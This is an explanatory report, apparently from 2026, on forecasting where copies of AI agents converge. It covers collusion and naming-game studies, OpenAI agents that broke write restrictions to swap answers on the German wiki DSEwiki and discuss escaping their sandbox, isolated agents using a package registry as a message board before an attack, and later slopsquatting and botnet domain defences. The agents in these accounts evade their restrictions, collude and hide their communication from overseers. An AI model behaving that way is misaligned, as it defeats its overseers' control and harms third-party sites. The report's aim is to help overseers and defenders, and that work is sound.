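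Other errors had different causes. Qwen3-4B's seekers favoured a number that several notes agreed on. As the group grew, more notes gave the true answer, while the guesses were less likely to agree. Qwen3-32B's holders posted so rarely in pairs that the prediction was too imprecise to count as wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met the criterion for precedent that the researchers had set in advance by 0.1 points, but its holders posted less in larger groups. Its seekers, like Qwen3-4B's, had favoured numbers that several notes agreed on. So a prediction that is too low in later rounds doesn't by itself show that copies are posting more.

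Strong evidence shows that precedent changes what Gemma's copies do, but no theory yet predicts its effect in a new model. Only 5 of the 14 tests that Tan and colleagues registered in advance met all their criteria.

Telling copies that they shared weights had less effect in larger groups. The researchers compared a prompt that described the others as instances of the same agent with one that described them as copies with the same weights. Mentioning the weights raised Gemma's collusion rate by 18 points with four copies and 11 points with eight, but by less than 5 with 16 or more. The wording affected whether copies posted but had little effect on where they posted, since over 90% of first-round notes went to the same title with either prompt.

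An overseer can account for precedent by sampling in stages. The first copies start with an empty folder or wiki, the next ones can read the notes the first left, and so on until the notes resemble those of a full deployment. This takes more work than running pairs but needs far fewer copies at once than the real group.

### When a group settles on its own name

In Tan's game, a copy couldn't see which titles the others had chosen unless it had already guessed one of them. If copies can see one another's choices, precedent can also change which name they converge on.

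Researchers use the naming game to study how a group settles on a convention. In each round, two agents each choose a name from a list, and they gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Then they play with other partners, remembering only their own last few games. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that populations of model copies could settle on one name without central direction. Some populations consistently favoured a name even though individual copies had shown no preference for it.

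This can make it impossible to predict the name from copies that haven't interacted. Suppose each copy is equally likely to choose "notes" or "handoff", but once one copy has chosen, all the others in its group follow. Half the groups then use only "notes" and the other half only "handoff". Sampling fresh copies would correctly give each name a 50% chance, but if the overseer watched for only one name, they would catch everything in half the groups and nothing in the rest.

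Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, started from an even less predictable case. When prompted 2,000 separate times to choose one of ten letters, without any memory of earlier games, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose each letter about equally often. When 16 copies then played the naming game, they usually chose whatever their partners had chosen most often in recent games. The copies didn't always settle on a single letter, and networks made up of tight clusters kept more competing letters than networks whose members were only a few steps apart.

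Other agents have formed different conventions outside games with a fixed list. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked the names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages from simulated towns, simple grid worlds and a public social network. The agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had come across it, and in the towns and on the social network they adopted shorter names more often. In follow-up experiments where agents had to refer to objects with no distinguishing features, independent populations settled on different labels.

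The option that stands out by default can still decide the outcome from the start. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a naming game with ten options in which copies of five models matched in all of their first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. An overseer could have predicted that by asking a single copy. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert shuffled the list for each prompt, which removed position as a clue.

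A larger group can also be more predictable than a small one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of different sizes choosing between two words. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that includes one of the researchers, larger populations became more predictable for every model and pair of words. Above a certain size, the same word was practically certain to win. That size was two agents in some cases and around 10,000 in others. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the other word may also be stable once a population has adopted it, but large populations with the same starting conditions never adopt it.

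The winning word was sometimes one that individual copies disfavoured, and in those cases an overseer who counted only first choices would have confidently predicted the wrong word. To forecast the outcome, Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then simulated large populations with those probabilities. An overseer could do something similar with file names by sampling what copies choose when a folder is empty, when it contains "notes.md" and when it contains "handoff.md".

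The forecast can also depend on who can see whose choices. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". With 1,000 agents, "she" won 95% of runs when all agents could interact, but "he" won 71% when each agent had only four contacts. With 100,000 agents, both figures rose to 100%.

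Copies may follow a majority even if they gain nothing from matching. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and their prompts didn't ask them to agree. Most of the ten models tested tended to adopt the majority's choice, so a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed.

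Agreement became very unlikely at a group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed in a group of 1,000, the largest in the experiment. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, but collusion did not increase with capability in Tan's groups of 16 copies. The two results are compatible because Tan's smaller groups depended mostly on default salience, while De Marzo's agents could see everyone's choices. Tan and colleagues ran only open models of up to 32 billion weights in their largest groups, so it is unclear how strongly the most capable models would respond to precedent on a wiki.

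Seeing one another's choices may also lead different models to make the same choice. In Tan's game, Qwen and Gemma mostly kept to their own pages. But in mixed naming games with seven families of models, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that groups adopted the stronger model's convention. An overseer of a mixed group with a visible list of pages should therefore give more weight to the stronger model's favourites.

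Even then, agents may not settle on one convention everywhere. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) reports that agents on the public wiki that inspired Tan's experiment tended to copy the wording of the page they were writing on. Across 17 choices between competing terms or habits, two uses on the same page agreed 19 percentage points more often than two uses on different pages. An overseer who searches every page for wording found on one of them would therefore miss pages where agents used different wording.

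## Predicting meeting places on the open web

The copies in the quiz game knew which wiki to use, so they only had to choose the same title. On the open web, agents also have to choose the same site. Two copies that would give a page the same title still won't find each other if one writes on a wiki and the other in a forum.

In *AI Agents Know Where to Find Each Other on the Web*, also known as the Schelling Atlas, Schmotz, Prinzhorn and colleagues (2026) studied which websites agents choose as meeting places. According to Tan and colleagues, Schmotz's team gave agents web access but no meeting place, and mapped where groups of two, three and ten met.

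Match rates for groups of different sizes are easy to misread because a meeting can mean that all the agents choose the same site or that at least two do. If three sites have the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two agents choose the same site 46% of the time. All the agents in a group of three do so 24% of the time, and all the agents in a group of ten only 0.6% of the time. But at least two agents in every group of ten meet, since there are only three sites. An overseer who wants to stop answers from leaking between copies should look at how often at least two agents meet.

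If an overseer runs a similar experiment with the deployed model, the agents' restrictions will matter a great deal, because an agent that can read the whole web but write to very little of it has far fewer meeting places to choose from.

### How investigators found DSEwiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on public sites, most of them on DSEwiki. People had edited this 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers only 20 times in the previous decade.

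The agents worked on timed tasks, usually a series of five questions whose answers they had to look up on the web. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. In one task, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then more than 43 minutes free before the second, without knowing what the second would be. Agents with the same task could therefore save one another a lot of work by posting answers.

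The agents first managed to write to DSEwiki on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to message one another openly, and Willison counts about 13,000 edits over the following week (*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names in six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

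The investigators went looking because of what METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found while investigating a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using an internal package registry as a message board. In its account of the same investigation, Redwood Research counts more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 agents that later joined the attack. Von Arx and her co-authors believe the agents on the wiki were a separate group.

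After the attack, the investigators tried several ways of finding other agents on the internet. In one, according to their description quoted by Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list categories of software that agents under this kind of restriction might still be able to write to. Its answers included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis". They then used a script to ask for examples in each category. The second example under "wikis" was UseModWiki, a program that reached version 1.0 in 2003. DSEwiki appears to run on a version of UseModWiki. The investigators found the agents' messages on DSEwiki in late August, according to Gizmodo.

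Before the investigators knew about DSEwiki, Kimi had listed the software it runs on, which is impressive given how obscure the program is. The list narrowed the search but did not identify the site itself. Many sites may run the same program, and somebody still had to look through them for signs of agents.

The first question was about what the agents could do, and the second, about which examples "come to mind", concerned salience. The first probably narrowed the options more. An overseer who listed the most famous wikis would have missed DSEwiki, because agents can't meet on a famous site if they can't write to it. Once the restrictions have ruled out the famous sites, an almost abandoned one can become an obvious choice.

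It is less clear what the second question contributed. Kimi and OpenAI's agents are different models, and different models often find different options salient. UseModWiki may have ranked high because many models think of it first, or just because few wiki programs fit the description. The investigators could have separated these explanations by asking several other models, including OpenAI's, and comparing the lists.

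### How much one correct guess shows

People who guess where agents might meet rarely publish the guess if they find nothing there. The DSEwiki case became public because the search succeeded, and one success doesn't tell us how often such searches work.

A fairer test would start with a dated list of predicted sites and report every site checked. It would also include a comparison group, since agents that have spread widely will turn up on some sites that nobody predicted. Suppose investigators check 40 sites from the list and find agents' messages on four of them. They also check 400 similar sites that weren't on the list, and again find messages on four. The success rate is 10% for the predicted sites and 1% for the others, so the list made each check ten times as productive. If the rate had been 10% for both groups, the list would have been no better than a random choice of similar sites,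 even though it led to the same four discoveries.

By August, the investigators also knew that OpenAI's agents had already used one unexpected place as a message board, so they were looking for another example of a known behaviour. An overseer in May would first have had to suspect that the agents would look for somewhere to write.

On DSEwiki, moderation was a quicker way to find the messages than forecasting. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, almost three months before the investigators found the site and two weeks before most of the posts appeared. A forecast might still have helped OpenAI work out which moderators to contact.

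Some of the agents' earlier attempts look easier to predict. The first attempt to edit a public wiki recorded on collusion.wiki was on 11 May, at publictestwiki.com. According to Willison's timeline, agents also posted test links that day on a UseModWiki sandbox page, where visitors can practise editing. A page made for test edits is an obvious place for an agent to find out whether it can post. Such pages would be sensible additions to a watch list, because they might reveal that agents are trying to write to the web before they have settled on a place to talk.

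### How the agents reached the wiki

How so many agents came to use DSEwiki is still unknown. The simplest possibility is that they found it separately, because each had the same restrictions and searched for a site it could write to. They may also have read the address somewhere, such as in a message on another site. Willison suggests that, if the agents were in training, those that used the wiki may have scored better, and training may have strengthened whatever led them there. That training would then have taught later agents where to look.

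The wiki's own records don't settle the matter. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), an outside reconstruction of the episode, notes that the first logged request went straight to the full address of the wiki's editing program, which would be consistent with somebody or something having supplied the address. But the log covers only requests to that program, so an agent that had first used a search engine or visited the site's home page would look the same. For many of the names in the editing records, there is also no sign of browsing before they began editing.

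If the agents found the wiki separately, the overseer could have predicted that they would meet there by giving fresh copies the same task and restrictions and recording where they tried to write. If most of them read the address in a message, fresh copies might never have gone there, and the overseer would have needed to find the message or predict where the first few agents would go.

If training taught the agents the address, the test result would depend on which version of the model the overseer tested. Copies from before the training would have had no particular reason to choose DSEwiki, while later copies might have gone straight to it. The overseer would have to repeat the test during training, because a list made at the start could be out of date within weeks.

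This last explanation holds only if the tasks were part of training, and the investigators don't know whether they were. If the tasks were only a test of the model, the agents' successes wouldn't have changed its weights, so later agents couldn't have learned the address that way.

The explanations may also combine, with a few agents finding the wiki by searching and the rest following their messages. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried a variety of venues", and most of the other sites that volunteers have found contain only a handful of posts. We would expect roughly this pattern if agents tried many places and then gathered where others had already succeeded. It could equally mean that DSEwiki was easier to use or kept better records.

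### Predicting the page once the site is known

The choice of page is better documented than the choice of site. Agents often built page titles out of their task, so an agent that had just started could arrive at nearly the same name as others without reading anything on the wiki. On 16 June, three agents separately created pages with these titles, as *The Mechanics of a Swarm* reports:

| Time | Title |
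|---|---|
| 19:26 | Sector61State5LiveRelay |
| 20:46 | Sector61State5FastSignal |
| 22:00 | Sector61State5FlashFeb25 |

The first half of each title comes from the task, and the second half varies. In the laboratory version of the wiki, where copies had to type an exact title, these three would not have met. On DSEwiki they could still meet, because they could see where others had been writing. An overseer who knew the task could have caught all three by watching for titles that began with "Sector61State5". Watching for a list of complete titles might have caught none.

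*The Mechanics of a Swarm* calls this pattern consistent with a focal point. The evidence supports little more than that, because an agent that had seen a similar title earlier could also have copied its form.

The agents' explicit agreements were a poorer guide to where they would write. Four agents proposed naming schemes with blanks for the details of each task. The schemes that others accepted worked only partly, and none lasted five hours. The only agents that used a scheme were those that wrote on a page containing the proposal after it was posted. An overseer who assumed that everybody would follow such a proposal would have been looking in the wrong place by the end of the day.

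Even when agents wanted to move to a new page, they often reused an old name. While a moderator was deleting pages, agents made backup copies by adding a prefix to the original titles. A search for the original title would still have found the copies.

Many agents went to existing pages instead of inventing a title. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* reports that when agents chose a page they hadn't written on before, they tended to favour each page in proportion to its share of the wiki's recent activity. In the researchers' model, a newcomer creates a page 26% of the time. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and goes to the page where that edit was made.

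An overseer who can see the same list of edits can use the model to forecast where newcomers will go. If 30 of the last 100 edits are on one page, the next newcomer goes there with probability 0.74 × 0.30, or about 22%. If the ten busiest pages account for 80 of the 100 edits, a watch list of those ten covers about 59% of newcomers. Another 26% create their own pages, and 15% go to quieter pages. The overseer could catch some of the new pages by adding a pattern based on the task, such as "Sector61State5", to the watch list.

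This forecast has to be updated constantly. The wiki stayed up as agents came and went, so a new agent could follow the list of recent edits to a page whose earlier writers had all finished. A watch list based on fresh copies might predict the names of the first pages, but not which of them would be busy on a particular afternoon.

*The Mechanics of a Swarm* reports that 44.9% of the names involved in coordination wrote their first line on a page they had created seconds earlier. This is well above the 26% in the copying model, but the two studies define their groups of agents differently, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The higher figure would make task-based patterns more useful relative to the list of busy pages.

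### Searching for traces

After the report appeared, volunteers found more sites, mostly by a different method. Within a few hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents had used and the phrases they had repeated. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

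The volunteers could find agents on a chemistry wiki by knowing how the agents wrote, without predicting that they would use that site. Sites found this way don't count as successful predictions, but an overseer could use them to test a prediction. The overseer could run fresh copies of the model under similar restrictions, list the sites they try to write to, and check how many of the volunteers' sites are on the list. To keep the test fair, the copies shouldn't be able to read the news coverage, which names some of the sites.

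Even a perfect score on that test would be limited evidence, because searches based on known phrases mostly find agents that resemble the ones already known. The searches could miss another company's agents, which might use different names and phrases, and OpenAI's own agents on sites where different wording caught on.

Traces also survive better on some sites than on others. DSEwiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, and Fractal, another of the sites, keeps those of more than 100, so collusion.wiki can't recover a few of the deleted pages. A site that keeps no history could have hosted a long conversation and now show no trace of it.

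These problems help to explain why the reported number of sites varied so much within a single week:

| Who counted | Number of sites | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 10 September | 1 | Sites the company had acknowledged |
| The report's authors, by 10 September | 10 | Sites they had added since publication |
| Fortune, 9 September | 12 | Sites beyond the original wiki |
| Swarmchasers, by 10 September | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |

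Some of these sites presumably appear in more than one count, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. Different standards of proof explain more of the gap between the counts than their dates, which are close together. OpenAI can check a site against its own records, whereas volunteers can read the posts but usually can't tell who was running the agents. According to Axios, nobody had independently confirmed many of the finds or traced most of the new sites to a particular company. A count of 14 likely sites and a count of one acknowledged site can therefore both be accurate.

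The estimated start date of the activity also depends on the standard of proof. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined about 30,000 scans, possibly made by AI agents, on a web security service. They conclude that agents were active by at least 6 March, two months before the previously reported incidents, and they found possible signs of agents from as early as November 2025. They also link some of the activity in the scans to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. They grade their evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

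Cable and colleagues describe agents using the security service to get around restrictions and reach more of the internet, but this doesn't show that the agents met there. An overseer testing a forecast of meeting places should count only the sites where agents exchanged messages, not every site they misused.

### OpenAI's response

By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had used the German wiki, but not that they had used any of the other sites. It promised a framework for disclosing similar events and said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly. The company said the review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. It didn't say how many sites its agents had used, so there could be many small meeting places.

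OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki for some time. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited it on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June, according to collusion.wiki. The investigators think OpenAI probably intervened to stop the agents. The final reports on the Hugging Face attack, published by OpenAI and METR on 26 August, didn't explicitly mention the wiki.

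Willison quotes a Reuters report in which anonymous sources said that OpenAI officials had kept the incident quiet for weeks and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison found a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was already public on what he described as dozens of websites.

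OpenAI could help forecasters most by publishing how the agents got to DSEwiki. Outsiders can see only what the agents posted, while OpenAI has the reasoning they wrote as they worked. If OpenAI searched that reasoning for each agent's first mention of the wiki, it could probably tell whether the agent had found the address through a search, read it in a message, or produced it without seeing it in the task.

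## Package names that models invent and others register first

The agents on DSEwiki were trying to share answers, so it is hard to tell how much of their convergence came from default salience and how much from searching or copying. A simpler case arises when models write code. They often recommend packages, which are ready-made software that a programmer installs by name, and some of these packages don't exist. Separate copies often invent the same name, although they aren't trying to match and can't see one another's answers.

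Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main package registries for Python and JavaScript. If an attacker registers a name that models invent, everyone who follows the models' advice installs the attacker's package, which can contain malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Like an overseer, the attacker has to predict what the models will choose, and a defender who predicts the names sooner can register them first.

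### How often the same name comes back

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on coding questions, some from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and others written by a language model. The models produced 576,000 code samples and recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those recommendations were for packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT models and 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

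To see whether these were random errors, the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. These figures imply that a second copy given the same prompt would invent the first copy's name about half the time (between 46% and 57%). That average combines many names that recurred every time with many that never did, so a forecaster who runs a prompt a few times can be nearly certain of some names and has almost no chance of predicting others.

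Many of the invented names are also the model's most likely answer rather than a product of random sampling. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended, and still invented 19.3% when they always chose the most likely token.

These copies are picking names without trying to match one another, and their favourites may change if they have a reason to match, as their favourite numbers and cities did. So a list of invented packages can predict what copies will try to install, but may not predict which package name they would use to leave one another messages.

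### Newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The rate was roughly twice as high for questions written by a language model as for those from Stack Overflow, which is another reason to take test prompts from real use.

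Each model answered each question only once, so the study can't update the 43% figure. It does show that names recur across different questions, and that the five models share some of them:

| Names | Number of names | Times invented | Average per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| All other invented names | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

A watch list of the 104 shared names would therefore contain less than 5% of the names but cover 42% of the inventions. It would probably cover somewhat less on new questions, because the 42% was measured on the same runs that produced the list.

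Most names are still particular to one or a few models. In the older study, 81% of the names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. Among Churilov's models, two models shared on average 22% of all the names that either invented. The figure was 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini but only 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the same company makes both Claude models. A defender who samples one model would miss most of the names that another invents, even if both come from the same developer.

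Churilov suggests that all the models invent the same name when tutorials and forum posts call a package by an informal name instead of the one needed to install it. Different companies train on much of the same text, so their models make the same mistake.

The names are much harder to guess without running a model. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, while almost half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages, and only 0.17% were names of packages that had disappeared from PyPI. A defender who listed likely misspellings of popular packages would have missed most of the invented names.

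### What happens when somebody takes a name

The security researcher Bar Lanyado ran the best-known test after noticing that models kept telling people to install "huggingface-cli". This is the name of a real tool, but people install it as part of a package with a different name. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado uploaded an empty package called "huggingface-cli" to PyPI, and another with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, the "huggingface-cli" package had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic.

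That number is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that their cause is unclear. Some of the people who installed the package may never have asked a model. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reported that Alibaba had included the faulty command in the installation instructions for one of its own projects. Anybody who followed those instructions was following a precedent, so we can't tell from the downloads how many copies of a model invented the name independently.

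A more recent invented name spread almost entirely by precedent. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered "react-codeshift", the name of an npm package that had never existed. The name combines two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *What is Slopsquatting?*, an Aikido article by Durnas, reports that it first appeared in a set of 47 instruction files that a language model had written for coding agents. People copied the files, and by the time Eriksen found the name it was in 237 code repositories. After he claimed it, the package still got a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions.

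Predicting the name in the original files would have required sampling the model that wrote them. Once the files were public, searching them was enough. Searching was also enough in a case that TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026. Researchers found references to unclaimed names in documentation for AI agents on 120 web domains, and agents installed packages from such references.

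Durnas also describes a package that did contain malware, called "unused-imports". A model asked for a tool that checks JavaScript code might suggest it instead of the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". In early February the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week. Aikido can't prove that the attacker chose the name because models invent it. A person could easily shorten the real name in the same way.

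### How defenders find and block the names

A defender asks one or more models many coding questions, collects the packages they recommend, and checks which are missing from the registry. The defender then ranks the missing names by how often they recur across repeated prompts, different questions and different models. The questions need to be varied. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which studies the problem in the programming language Rust, describes a tool called HFuzzer that generates diverse coding tasks and triggers more distinct invented names than an earlier tool did.

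Registries can also rank them by looking at which missing packages people try to install. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that the logs of these failed requests could help registries spot slopsquatting. Unlike samples from a model, the logs also include names that people mistyped or found in old instructions.

Some names that look invented come from correct code. Python programmers install a package called "scikit-image", for example, but refer to it in their code as "skimage". A defender who counts every unfamiliar name in the code would mistake "skimage" for an invention. Churilov's first version listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them came from correct code of this kind. This and other corrections lowered each model's measured rate of invention by about a fifth.

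The opposite mistake is to trust a name because it is in the registry. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations by coding models that run on a user's own computer. About half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so a tool that checks only whether a package exists would have let them through. The researchers describe these names as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but attackers did not necessarily register them all after sampling a model. One name, "pil", accounts for 36 of the flags and comes from PIL, the name that Python code uses for Pillow, a real image-processing package.

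Once the defender has a ranked list, the registry can prohibit the names on it, or the defender can register harmless packages under them, as Eriksen did. In April 2026 Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. PyPI reported that its list of prohibited names and naming rules left 41 of the more than 100 Python names open to registration. Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names. The registries' ordinary rules therefore already prevented attackers from registering more than half of the names on the combined list. Neither registry appears to sample models routinely and reserve the names they invent, so these results mostly show the effect of general precautions.

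When npm removes malware, it can put an empty placeholder under the package's name so that nobody else can use it. Churilov's models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before PyPI or npm removed it, since removing a package doesn't change a model's weights.

This may make the defender's job easier than an overseer's. Copies that want to meet have a reason to try somewhere else if their first choice is closed, which is called displacement. They may also avoid an obvious place if they expect an overseer to be watching it. A coding agent might try another package when an install fails, but it is looking for working software and has no reason to hide the name from PyPI. We can therefore learn little about either problem from success in blocking invented packages.

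So far, attackers have taken few of the names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented. One package contained malware, another was empty, and the publisher of a third said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Reserving all 2,282 names would have prevented those 25 registrations, only one of which is known to have been malicious. Cost probably didn't hold attackers back, because the whole set of samples cost only about $1,160.

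A mistake also let Churilov test whether publishing a list of invented names attracts attackers. The list of names that all five models had invented was online from 30 April to 7 November 2026. One of the 104 published names was registered, with an empty package, as were 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The main comparison, between the published names and those that four of the five models had invented, also found no effect. But the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%, so defenders still have good reason to keep their lists private.

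Developers can also try to train models not to invent package names. When Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on examples that contained only real packages, its rate of invention fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### Invented web domains

Besides package names, models invent other things that people and agents then try to fetch. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used such inventions to run their own code through popular AI assistants. Web addresses are a common example. The security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 brands' sites. According to Apostol, in *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts*, 34% of the 131 addresses the model gave were wrong, and most of the wrong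 ones led to domains that were unregistered, parked or inactive.

*Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a large watch list of domains invented by models. The team wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and ran them on two models at three temperatures. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, from which the team extracted about 250,000 unregistered domains. It prioritized those that appeared even at the lowest temperature and those that both models invented, then watched for new registrations.

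On 8 March 2026, both models invented addresses on a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace, and did so at every temperature. On 31 March, somebody registered the domain and used it for a fake shop that stole payment details. Unit 42 detected the registration the same day. In another case, an attacker registered a predicted domain 51 days after the models produced it and used it to distribute a malicious Android app. The team lists three more successful predictions, with lead times of 35 to 45 days.

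These cases show that a watch list can give a defender several weeks' warning. We can't tell from them how often it does, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 250,000 domains were registered, or how many similar domains were registered that the models didn't invent.

They also don't show that the attackers got the names from a model. Unit 42 argues that the attacker behind the fake shop came up with the domain the same way Unit 42's own models did. Its evidence is that the attacker built the site with an AI coding assistant, which doesn't establish how they chose the address. In another case, an attacker registered a domain resembling a bank's on 1 April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it and two months before one of those models was released. That domain was a brand name followed by "business", which a person could easily have thought of. A defender doesn't need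 to know who thought of it first, but the distinction matters for judging whether sampling a model adds anything to a list of brand names with "login" or "business" attached. Unit 42 could test this by comparing how often attackers register domains from the model's output and from such a list.

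## How defenders registered malware domains in advance

Unit 42 had to sample language models to guess which domains criminals might register. But some malware computes its own domains, so defenders who get hold of the program can run it and obtain the exact list. Defenders have done this since at least 2008, sometimes for millions of names at once, and their experience shows that things can go wrong even when the prediction is perfect.

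### How a domain generation algorithm works

A botnet is a network of infected computers that follow a criminal's instructions. The computers need somewhere to collect those instructions, and malware authors have changed the place whenever the police caught up. Gabriel Andrews, who co-chairs a public safety group at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, tells the story in ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026). Early malware contained a fixed numerical address, so the police seized the address. Authors then used a domain name, which they could point at a new server whenever they liked, and the police seized the name. So authors turned to domain generation algorithms (DGAs), which work like this:

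1. Each infected machine reads a seed, which is a value the criminal can also know, such as today's date.
2. The machine feeds the seed into the algorithm and gets a list of, say, 250 domain names. The same seed always gives the same list.
3. The criminal has already run the same algorithm and registered one name on the list.
4. The machine tries the names. Most don't exist, but the registered one leads to a server with instructions.
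5. The next day, the date changes and so does the list.

The malware and the criminal meet without exchanging a message, but they rely on a shared calculation instead of a focal point. A defender who wants to stop the meeting has to register all 250 names, because the criminal needs only one.

Researchers work out the algorithm from a sample of the malware and run it with future dates to list the domain names it will generate. They then register those names themselves or ask the registries, which manage all the names under an ending such as .com or .de, to block them. They can point the names they register to a sinkhole, a server that records which machines connect to it, and then tell network owners which machines to clean.

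In late 2008, the security company FireEye began registering domain names before the criminals behind Srizbi, a spam botnet, could register them. FireEye ran out of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control of the botnet.

### The Conficker lists

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers that lacked a recent security update. Its first version computed 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org). A second version, released in late December, computed 250 a day under eight. A year after the worm appeared, these versions were still on 5 to 13 million computers, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

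Researchers worked out the algorithm easily, but registering the names cost money. By late January 2009, the security company Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, presumably 250 for each version. At $10 a name, for example, that would cost $5,000 a day. Other companies contributed, but Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, calls the method "fundamentally unsustainable".

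The registries could block names without anybody buying them. Three companies ran the registries for all five original domain endings, and they agreed to help at a meeting in Atlanta in early February. ICANN waived its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese registry also agreed to help, more readily than the defenders had expected. On 12 February the defenders announced themselves as a group, later known as the Conficker Working Group. By then they had registered every name for the next ten days.

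The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 top-level domains. (The Rendon Group also gives the number as 116.) Registering a day's names at $10 each would have cost $500,000. Most of the new top-level domains belonged to individual countries, and defenders had less than three weeks to contact them all. Some national registries refused to block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most of them cooperated in the end.

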